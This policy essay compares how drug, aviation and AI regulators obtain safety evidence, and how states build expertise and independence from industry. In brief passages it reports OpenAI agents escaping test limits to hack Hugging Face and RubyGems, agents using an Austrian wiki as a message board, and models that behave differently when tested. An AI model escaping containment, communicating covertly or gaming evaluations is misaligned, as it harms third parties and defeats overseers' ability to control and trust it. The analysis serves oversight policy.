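In 1982 MITI started a ten-year project to leap ahead of American computing. Most computers then carried out instructions one at a time, but the "Fifth Generation" machines were meant to use many processors at once to draw inferences from stored facts and rules. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the number of young engineers at around 100. They worked at a joint institute that MITI and the companies set up.

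The engineers largely built what they had promised. The IPSJ Computer Museum lists five models of parallel machine, one with 512 processors, and calls the system the fastest of its kind in the world. But hardly anyone wanted it, because ordinary processors had improved so quickly that special hardware for logical reasoning offered little advantage, and AI research was moving towards methods that learn from data. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls the result a disastrous failure and notes that demand stayed low even when MITI gave the software away.

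Other assessments were more favorable. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the computer scientist Philip Treleaven thought the most valuable part was the original plan, for which MITI had brought together Japan's leading experts, gathered the best information from abroad and shared the conclusions with industry. A June 1992 New York Times article, quoted by Thayer Watkins, credits the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. The higher figure must include people who did related research at companies, since the project itself employed only about 100.

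MITI had good contacts and capable officials and still backed the wrong technology. Its contacts may even have made this more likely, because a country's leading experts can all agree on the same mistake. MITI did limit the damage. The project cost about ¥5 billion a year and, unlike Concorde, ended roughly on schedule. Japan had no treaty obligation to continue it, and no factory town depended on the machines.

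### Small agencies at the edge of government

Breznitz and Ornston (2013), in *The Revolutionary Power of Peripheral Agencies*, doubt that a powerful agency like MITI is the right model for fast-moving industries, though they accept that it can help mature ones grow. They think that where firms compete through rapid innovation, a government has to keep trying radically new policies, and that agencies at the edge of the public sector are more likely to do this. Their examples are Finland's Sitra, a research and development fund, and Israel's Office of the Chief Scientist, a small unit in the trade ministry. Both started with little money or prestige and helped economies with little high technology become leaders in it.

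There are good reasons why weakness might help. Ministers seldom interfere with an office they hardly notice, and a failed experiment does little harm. An office that cannot give orders also has to find out what firms need. The Israeli office, for example, paid part of the cost of research projects that companies proposed. Under Stigler's theory of capture, an industry also has no reason to take over an agency that controls nothing it wants.

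But a successful experiment eventually needs a larger organisation to run it. Rainer Kattel, Wolfgang Drechsler and Erkki Karo argue in *How to Make an Entrepreneurial State* (2022) that governments therefore need both new, often informal groups to try things out and stable bureaucracies to keep the useful results going. They call this combination "agile stability".

AISI began much like one of Breznitz and Ornston's agencies, as a small taskforce that could ignore many of the civil service's habits. Obscurity no longer protects it now that the prime minister and the AI companies pay attention to its findings. The argument for small agencies is also weaker for safety than for innovation, because a failed experiment in overseeing AI could hurt people who never agreed to take part, while a failed research grant wastes some money.

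### What AI ministers have to work with

The United Arab Emirates appointed the first AI minister in 2017, and many governments have followed. Outlook Business reports that Albania gave the title of minister of state for AI to a virtual assistant called Diella. The human ministers have very different resources.

| Government | Post or ministry | Legal duties on AI | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
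| United Arab Emirates | Minister of state since 2017 | Coordinating the national AI strategy | An office attached to the prime minister's |
| Canada | Minister since May 2025 | A general AI bill lapsed in January 2025 | Officials of the industry department, which also has a small safety institute |
| Kazakhstan | Full ministry since September 2025 | Carrying out an AI law of November 2025 | The former digital ministry |
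| Germany | Digital ministry since May 2025 | Carrying out the EU AI Act | Units from six ministries |
| United Kingdom | Minister with a seat at the cabinet table | None that lets the minister block a model | AISI, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year |
| Kerala and Tamil Nadu | State ministers since May 2026 | National AI policy belongs to India's central government | Mainly the states' existing IT officials |

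Kazakhstan and Germany have the clearest legal duties on this list, and Britain has by far the strongest team for testing frontier models. Canada also has a testing body, but it started with only C$50 million over five years, about 2% of the C$2.4 billion AI package the government announced in 2024. Most of that package was for computing power.

Kerala put its AI minister, P. K. Kunhalikutty, in the state cabinet on 20 May, and Tamil Nadu appointed R. Kumar the next day. Kerala is also renaming its IT department and adding an AI branch and an emerging technology branch to its IT agency. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the software company Infosys, told Moneycontrol that Indian states had appointed IT ministers before but had never given them enough money to make a big difference. The entrepreneur Umakant Soni worried that ministers who understand little about AI could damage the industry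 they want to help. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of Infosys, defended having AI ministers, saying that someone has to coordinate training, promotion and regulation.

Priyank Kharge, the IT minister of neighbouring Karnataka, prefers a general technology portfolio, which would not need a new name if AI went out of fashion. Mintech's history shows the drawback of that approach, but a narrow ministry also has a drawback, because its minister's importance depends on AI's and the minister therefore has a reason to promote the technology.

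Evans's theory suggests that these ministers will make contacts in industry much faster than they gain independence from it. Companies will ask for meetings in the first week, whereas a government needs years to build a staff with its own expertise and career paths. Evans used Kerala to show that a state can have close ties with groups other than industrialists, since communist-led governments there had strong links to peasants and workers. An AI minister in Kerala could likewise consult unions, hospitals and teachers as regularly as software companies. A student in Peck and colleagues' seminar drew the more cautious lesson that a state can get too close to any single group.

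Germany's digital ministry has the most obvious dual mandate. Omaar explains in *Germany's New Digital Ministry Will Make or Break The Government's AI Ambitions* that the ministry took over responsibility for the EU AI Act from the justice ministry and for the digital economy from the economics ministry. Its first minister, Karsten Wildberger, came from business and belonged to no party. Omaar wants the ministry to cut the cost of complying with laws like the AI Act, and is more worried about it protecting German firms from foreign competition than about it neglecting safety. The ministry may well make compliance cheaper without making AI less safe, but the same minister will have to judge whether it has, and the savings to companies will be noticed before any added risk.

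In Britain, Narayan belongs to both the Cabinet Office and the business department. He said in October that the prime minister had given him a cabinet seat because the government's first duty was to keep the country safe, and called public safety a "non-negotiable priority". *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government also planned to change the law and introduce new arrangements for responding to AI incidents. His Cabinet Office role may help Narayan resist the business department, although he also has to speak for it.

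### The Treasury's plan of 24 October

The Budget measures that Chancellor John Healey announced on 24 October 2026 combine support for British AI firms with protection against AI's dangers. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up the itemised sums and finds that £415 million of £621 million, or two-thirds, goes to four security programmes. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists them:

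- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab;
- £120 million for AISI;
- £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in important computer systems;
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", including £25 million to support British AI and cyber security innovators.

Most of Britain's security money pays for using AI to defend against attacks and diseases. Only AISI's £120 million, about 19% of the £621 million, is mainly for checking AI itself. Britain may therefore be less focused on safety than the comparison with the AEC suggests. Defensive tools are useful, but they also create customers for AI companies, and a government could spend heavily on them and still know little about the next model.

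The biosecurity lab will also receive up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice what the government is putting into it. The credits let the lab use the companies' models without paying, and they probably cost the companies much less than their face value. They are a sensible way to give scientists access to the best tools. But the government will be accepting a large gift from two companies while asking them to let AISI test their unreleased models, and either company could reduce both the credits and the testing access. The lab would be in a stronger position if it could switch to other models without rebuilding its software.

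The same plan adds £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI companies. Reeves said in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* that the Sovereign AI Unit had bought shares in three companies and provided computing power to six. Its chair, James Wise, remains a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton. ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains* reports that other staff would come from AISI and the unit would help companies "navigate and shape regulatory innovation".

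This is the embeddedness Evans recommends, since an experienced investor knows which start-ups are good. The autonomy is harder to see. Wise's firm could gain from the fund's decisions unless he stays out of those that affect it, and officials who move from testing AI to investing in it may later move back. According to BusinessCloud, the government also made Raia Hadsell, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, an ambassador for Britain's place at the forefront of both AI innovation and security. None of this shows that anyone has acted improperly, but AISI should keep the staff who judge models separate from those who choose investments.

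### The case for promotion

A government has every right to want a successful AI industry. In the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, Reeves argued as chancellor that if Britain does nothing, other countries or a few very rich people will decide how the technology develops. Narayan made a similar point in the October plan, saying that Britain could not rely entirely on overseas technology. A government that depends on foreign companies for its essential software may hesitate to annoy them.

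The UK is using some of Korea's methods. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* describes a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, under which the state will be an early buyer of new kinds of chips, much as Korea's telephone company bought ETRI's exchange. Orders have an advantage over grants because the buyer can test the product and refuse to pay if it does not work.

Promoting an industry can also produce the experts needed to oversee it. Glickman points out in *AI and Tech Industrial Policy* that until recently the US government paid for most research on AI and related fields. In the 1960s its defence research agency turned a few small projects into a large discipline, and public money kept the work going when companies lost interest. Those programmes trained people whom governments and companies could later hire. A domestic industry also trains people, and a country without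 one has to recruit its testers abroad or train them from scratch.

Training specialists takes a long time. Taiwan sponsored thousands of students to study science and engineering overseas, and for two decades most stayed there. A subsidised company may also hire the people a safety institute wants. Supporting universities and public laboratories avoids part of this problem, because it trains specialists without giving the state a financial interest in any company's success.

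If a government supports companies directly, it should set its conditions early. Evans found that the firms which Brazil, India and South Korea had helped to create later formed alliances with companies such as IBM, and then needed their governments much less. Britain could require any company that takes money from the Sovereign AI Fund to give AISI access to its models for testing. That would establish a useful rule for British firms while they are small, but it would do little about the most capable models, whose American developers do not need the fund's money, although they want the British government as a customer.

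## Who produces the safety evidence: drugs, aircraft and AI models

Companies produce most of the evidence that their drugs and aircraft are safe, because they have the product, the money and most of the engineers. Regulators differ in how much of that evidence they see. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the form of drug trials and examines the results before a company may sell the drug. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees carry out many checks on its behalf. AISI and CAISI run their own tests on AI models, but only on those that developers agree to show them.

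### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

In the summer of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts that the company's laboratory had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining supply, but its legal grounds for doing so were very narrow. The company had called the product an elixir, which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it contained none.

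The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could go ahead. The law did not require proof that the drug worked.

Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) describes how FDA pharmacologists and physicians spent the 1940s and 1950s working out what a good application under this law should contain. They reasoned that they couldn't judge a drug with serious side effects safe without knowing whether it worked, so they asked about effectiveness years before Congress required them to. Carpenter calls this influence over how an industry thinks about evidence "conceptual power", and distinguishes it from the power to refuse an application.

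In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the month before and who, as a student in 1937, had helped with animal tests of the Massengill elixir. Kelsey thought Merrell's evidence relied too heavily on doctors' testimonials. Whenever the 60-day review period was about to end, she told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock. In early 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage. She asked Merrell about it, and then asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, which Merrell did not have. By the end of the year doctors in Germany and Australia had connected the drug with severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

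Merrell contacted Kelsey or her superiors about 50 times to complain or ask for a decision, but it could not ignore her questions because it could not sell the drug until she was satisfied. A regulator that can refuse a product can also use that power to get information about it.

Kelsey could not stop Merrell from giving out thalidomide for "investigational" use. The company supplied about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, and *Certified Safe* attributes 17 abnormal births in the United States to the drug. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 therefore covered testing as well as sale. Companies now had to notify the FDA before trying a drug on people. To sell it, they had to show in well-controlled trials that it worked and wait for the agency to approve it.

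Under the system that grew from this law, a company pays for its trials but usually discusses their design with the FDA first. It then gives the agency the results for individual patients, and FDA statisticians redo the analysis. FDA inspectors also visit some of the clinics. An official who has read the full results for every company's blood pressure drugs will notice things that a company can't see from its own trials.

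The 1962 law also required the FDA to re-examine the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938. With help from the National Academy of Sciences, the agency reviewed more than 3,400 products and found over 1,000 of them ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing them for years.

Even a well-run trial can miss rare harms. If *n* patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the highest rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result comes from

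(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a harmful side effect never appears in a trial of 3,000 patients, its true rate could still be one in 1,000, or 1,000 cases among a million users. For harms this rare, the FDA depends on reports from doctors and companies after approval, which are much weaker evidence than a trial.

### Delay and fees

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards, and Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs would have been worse than the rest. Like the NRC, the FDA gets more blame for the harm it allows than for the harm its delays cause. But Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that the productivity of drug research had fallen about threefold in Britain and sixfold in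 the United States, so the American law probably explains only part of the decline.

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies for reviewing their drug applications, provided it met deadlines. The agency hired more reviewers, and the median approval time for a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs, and the agency negotiates its targets with the industry every five years.

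A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so it cannot buy an approval with the fee. The FDA's review deadlines are more worrying. In 2008 Carpenter and two medical researchers reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but deadlines could plausibly have this effect, because a reviewer who is short of time will ask fewer questions.

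### Why delegation worked in aviation

Some aircraft systems have to meet a standard that no trial could confirm. A failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying for a single aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and assumptions about how pilots will react. They come to understand the system very well by doing this analysis, but a regulator who reads only the result has to trust their assumptions.

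The FAA has never employed enough engineers to do all this work. For decades it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. In 2019 its acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing everything itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year.

Delegation had worked well for several reasons. The FAA chose the engineers itself, dealt with them directly, and kept the newest and riskiest features for its own staff to review. Aircraft changed slowly, so those staff had usually seen similar features before. Crashes were public, independent investigators explained them, and a manufacturer whose aircraft crashed lost orders. Drug companies have much less to fear from a hidden defect, because patients who die after taking a drug were often already ill and might have died anyway.

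*Certified Safe* cites the safety record of American commercial flights as a reason to copy the FAA's methods for AI, noting only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. The count leaves out 346 people who died abroad in an aircraft model the FAA had certified. A collision over Washington in January 2025 killed another 67 people, though it had nothing to do with how the FAA certifies aircraft.

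In 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air commerce. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they intended only to correct a public perception, not to change the agency's organisation or functions. The 1996 law is therefore weak evidence on whether safety improves when an agency stops both promoting and regulating an industry.

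The FAA later delegated more. Under a 2005 rule, it began to authorise whole units within companies, and company managers chose the members. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office supervising it had about 45 staff, or one for every 33 members.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The original version acted only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor and could act again each time the pilot countered it.

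Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that several Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew of this test and did not report it to the agency.

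The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, had been changed to work at low speeds, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not. Those officials had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

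In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. In December the FAA calculated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people.

Boeing concealed information from the FAA, and delegation made this easier because no FAA engineer had to put together a complete account of the system. The knowledge was spread among Boeing employees, and in a 2016 survey 39% of those working on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure. A better-informed FAA might still have been deceived.

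### The reforms of 2020

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and the company's managers may not interfere with those employees. The FAA may not delegate work on a new critical feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can steer an aircraft without the pilot's input.

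These changes should help the FAA learn about a new system before it hands the work over, but they do not remove the pressure on people the manufacturer pays. In February 2024, an expert panel required by law reported that Boeing's organisation still left room for retaliation against these people. The month before, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. In September 2025, the FAA again let Boeing issue some of the certificates for individual aircraft, in alternate weeks, so that FAA inspectors could spend more time in the factory.

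### What developers let AI testers see

AI testers cannot require a company to hand over data, as the FDA can, or withhold a certificate, as the FAA can. CAISSI, whose full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before public release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

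Developers can give testers quite generous access, which an outsider with an ordinary account would not have. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given both institutes early versions of its safeguards, internal documents, and the scores that its misuse detectors assigned to the testers' requests. AISI ran OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off on its Zero Energy range.

But neither institute has a legal right to any of it, or to a model's weights, its training records or the logs of what it does inside the company. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) praises AISI's work but warns that its access to unreleased models has been under threat. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), calling for statutory powers of access and a power to stop a release.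 It noted that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

The American government can also cut off AISI's access to models. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 it blocked non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The ban did not last for everyone, since the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing a Mythos model by September. But during such a ban, a British law requiring developers to share their models could force an American company to break one country's law to obey the other's.

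### A framework nobody outside can read

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary system for testing the most capable models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. National security agencies develop classified tests of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not authorize the government to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

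Officials finished the detailed framework by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the full title. Developers may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that can ban foreigners from using their products.

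Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to pass the tests and some questions would be useful to attackers. That does not justify hiding the rules on which models the framework covers or what happens after a bad result. The FDA keeps companies' trade secrets confidential, but it publishes what they have to prove.

The Federation also objects that the NSA both writes the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes adding federally funded research centres as assessors. These already have secure buildings and technical staff, and take no money from developers. The extra step would take time, perhaps much of a 30-day window.

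In late September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president spoke of preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### Tests from private suppliers

CAISSI gets some of its tests from companies, which is not surprising given its small budget. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first test to come out of its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. The government chose the subject, and Scale's researchers worked alongside CAISSI's. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which got roughly half the questions right on average, while the best got about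 67%.

Scale found no pattern of models refusing questions that offered high risk and little benefit. Models usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

DualChem does not directly show how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Measuring that would take something like a drug trial, in which some novices attempt a harmless stand-in task with the model's help and others without it. Such a trial is slow and expensive, but without one, a high score on written questions could lead people to overestimate or underestimate how much the model would help.

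Scale told FedScoop that it could easily build similar tests in any field the government cared about. If Scale built them all, CAISSI would own tests that its staff had not learned to make. Scale also has its own interests, since it has long sold training data to AI developers, and Meta, which builds models, bought 49% of it in 2025. None of this suggests that DualChem is biased, but CAISSI needs people who could tell if a later test was biased.

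Several American states have considered requiring AI developers to hire outside evaluators. CSIS reports that legislators in California and New York dropped this requirement before passing their bills, while Illinois kept it. An evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays is in much the same position as Boeing's engineers, unless a public body approves the evaluator and sees the full results.

### The EU AI Office's powers

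The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers than AISI or CAISSI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out what it can do:

- demand documents and information (Article 91);
- test a model or have others test it, and demand the access this requires (Article 92);
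- order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU (Article 93);
- impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

For any company with turnover above €500 million, the 3% is the larger figure. The Commission can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. Developers are therefore under some of the pressure to answer that Kelsey could put on a drug company, although they do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

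Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the EU AI Office's evaluation unit at 36, about a third of AISI's technical staff. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may be a cheap way to find out what a small team would miss.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores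 a first request gets a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. The office did not write to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some of them. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests in August.

The office faced its first hard cases that summer. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Researchers later disclosed that in May OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI sent no formal report on RubyGems, and that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. OpenAI did file a report about agents that had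 used an Austrian wiki as a message board.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models. In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, and on 5 December Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) relayed a report from unnamed sources that formal investigations could begin that month. In the first four months of its powers, the office mostly used them to ask questions. Starting with questions is sensible, since a recall based on poor information would probably fail in court.

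### Moves between government and AI firms

When only a few officials see the evidence, their previous employers and the ones they hope to work for next matter more. AISI's chief scientist came from Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year.

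On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about another case. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), concerns Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA spends public money on ambitious research, much of it related to AI. Anthropic had appointed Clifford to what Onwurah called a global lobbying role, and he intended to keep the ARIA post.

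Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it, and how it would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal, in which a person stays out of particular decisions. Recusal can keep a chair out of decisions on grant applications from Anthropic or a competitor, but the chair would still know what dozens of research teams are planning. However, ARIA does not test or regulate models, so the appointment did not compromise any of AISI's results.

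Drug regulators have been losing reviewers to industry for longer than AI evaluators have. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad found in 2016 that 15 of 26 cancer and blood-disease reviewers who had left the FDA went on to work or consult for drug companies. Their study did not test whether those reviewers had been lenient. At the FDA, statisticians, pharmacologists and superiors can see the same file and challenge a lenient reviewer, and the agency publishes its main reviews after approving a drug. AI testing has fewer such checks. A government that cannot practically ban these moves could at least have a second team repeat part of each important evaluation, and keep anyone negotiating a job with a developer from working on evaluations of that developer's models.

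### Which arrangement teaches the state most

| Body | Who runs the tests | What the state sees | Its power over release | Where it is likely to be ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Companies, to the agency's standards | Full results from every applicant | Must approve first | Rare harms after approval |
| FAA before 2020 | Manufacturers, with many checks delegated to their employees | Selected analyses and test flights | Must approve first | New systems it had delegated |
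| AISI | Its own staff | Models that developers agree to share | None | Whatever developers withhold |
| CAISSI | Its own staff and private partners | Models that developers agree to share | None | Whatever developers withhold, and how its suppliers build tests |
| EU AI Office | Developers, though the office can test too | Documents and models on demand | Can restrict or recall | Anything 36 people have no time to examine |

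AISI's staff probably learn the most from each model they see, because they design and run the tests themselves. The FDA learns the most about a whole industry, because it has compared rival companies' results for decades and its reviewers can demand any missing evidence. The FAA's experience with MCAS suggests that regulators who delegate learn the least about new features, which they most need to understand.

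An FDA for AI would have no equivalent of the standard drug trial, at least for testing whether humans can control a model. *Certified Safe* lists the lack of reliable experiments among the main obstacles to its plan, and calls for better tests before any licensing starts. If a model completes 10,000 independent test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be three in 10,000, or 300 failures a day for a model that does a million tasks a day. A model that can tell when it is being tested may fail more often than that.

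But the FDA did not have a settled form of trial in 1938 either. It worked one out over the next quarter-century, largely by reading applications and finding fault with them. A government could start the same process for AI, even without the power to refuse approval, by requiring developers to submit the complete results of the safety tests they already run, including failed ones. AISI could then repeat a sample of the tests. Developers would object that the results reveal trade secrets, which is a reason to keep them strictly confidential. Developers could also run fewer tests, so the government would soon have to set a minimum. It should avoid fixing a detailed list, because tests like Zero Energy can become too easy within weeks.

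A check at the point of release would also come too late to prevent some harm. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were still in testing, as thalidomide was when American doctors gave it to patients. In 1962 Congress extended the drug laws to cover trials, and *Certified Safe* similarly proposes requiring developers to get permission before training a very large model. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the incidents have raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a developer's tests.

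## What happens when technical findings displease politicians

Politicians may dislike a technical body's findings even when it has all the evidence it needs and tests a product well. The Atomic Energy Commission delayed such a conflict by not publishing its revised accident figures, but three other American bodies could not avoid one. In 1953 a commerce secretary forced out the director of the National Bureau of Standards over its findings on a battery additive, then had to reinstate him. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its own technology office. In June 2026, according to a newspaper report, White House officials told CAISSI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

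### A paint and a battery powder

The National Bureau of Standards belonged to the Commerce Department, and testing products for regulators was a tiny part of its work. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's own history, puts the cost at about $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05% of the budget. The main customers for these tests were the Federal Trade Commission, which dealt with misleading advertisements, and the Post Office, which dealt with mail fraud. The bureau also sold cheap pamphlets on whole classes of products. It avoided naming brands because manufacturers would call criticism of their products unfair, and competitors would complain if it praised a product. But a manufacturer could always reply that its product was different from the rest of its class.

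In the summer of 1942, the National Bureau of Standards tested a waterproofing paint called Aquella on four walls and rated the results good or excellent. After eight months, it rated three walls good and one poor. New York City's building board approved the paint and published only the first report, and two magazines then praised it. The bureau's director, Edward Condon, wrote to one of them that Aquella was no better than other coatings, and the bureau sent copies of the letter to more than 20,000 people who asked about the paint. Georgia's governor complained on behalf of people who hoped to sell it, and in 1946 Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace retracted the letter, although nobody had questioned the measurements.

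AD-X2 caused far more trouble. It was a powder, mostly sodium and magnesium sulphates, that the Californian businessman Jess Ritchie sold as a way to revive dying car batteries. The bureau had told the public for years that such additives did no good. Ritchie insisted that AD-X2 was different and persuaded senators to take up his case.

A slow recharge can revive some weak batteries without the powder, so the bureau's staff compared treated batteries with similar untreated ones, charging and discharging both in the same way. They discussed the method with Ritchie before more tests in 1952. According to TIME, the bureau tested AD-X2 three times and found it worthless each time.

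Many customers said Ritchie's battery powder, AD-X2, worked, but those who added it and then recharged the battery couldn't tell which had helped. A test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, requested by a Senate committee, found some differences between treated and untreated batteries. In February 1953 the Post Office barred Ritchie's company from selling AD-X2 by mail. Sinclair Weeks, a manufacturer who had just become President Eisenhower's commerce secretary, got the order suspended. At the end of March he forced out the director of the National Bureau of Standards, the physicist Allen Astin, saying that the bureau had not been "sufficiently objective" and had ignored the judgement of the marketplace.

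### How Astin kept his job

Distillations recounts that Francis Loomis, the outgoing president of the American Physical Society, read about Astin's dismissal in the newspaper on 31 March and telephoned his successor, Enrico Fermi. History Today's *AD-X2* describes how employees found two dozen carnations at the bureau's gates on 3 April, with a card in memory of Astin and the bureau's traditions. Many staff threatened to resign, which would have hurt the armed forces because the bureau did a great deal of weapons research for them.

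Weeks soon agreed to keep Astin for a few months. APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024) describes Astin's speech on 1 May, in which he defended the bureau's values to about 500 physicists. In August Weeks gave way completely, and TIME quoted him calling Astin "a member of my team".

Weeks had also asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the tests. Its committee, under the metallurgist Zay Jeffries, reported that autumn that the bureau's work on batteries was excellent and that the evidence supported its view of AD-X2. Protests had already won Astin his job back by then, but the review was still useful because the committee was independent of the bureau and could settle whether the bureau had been biased.

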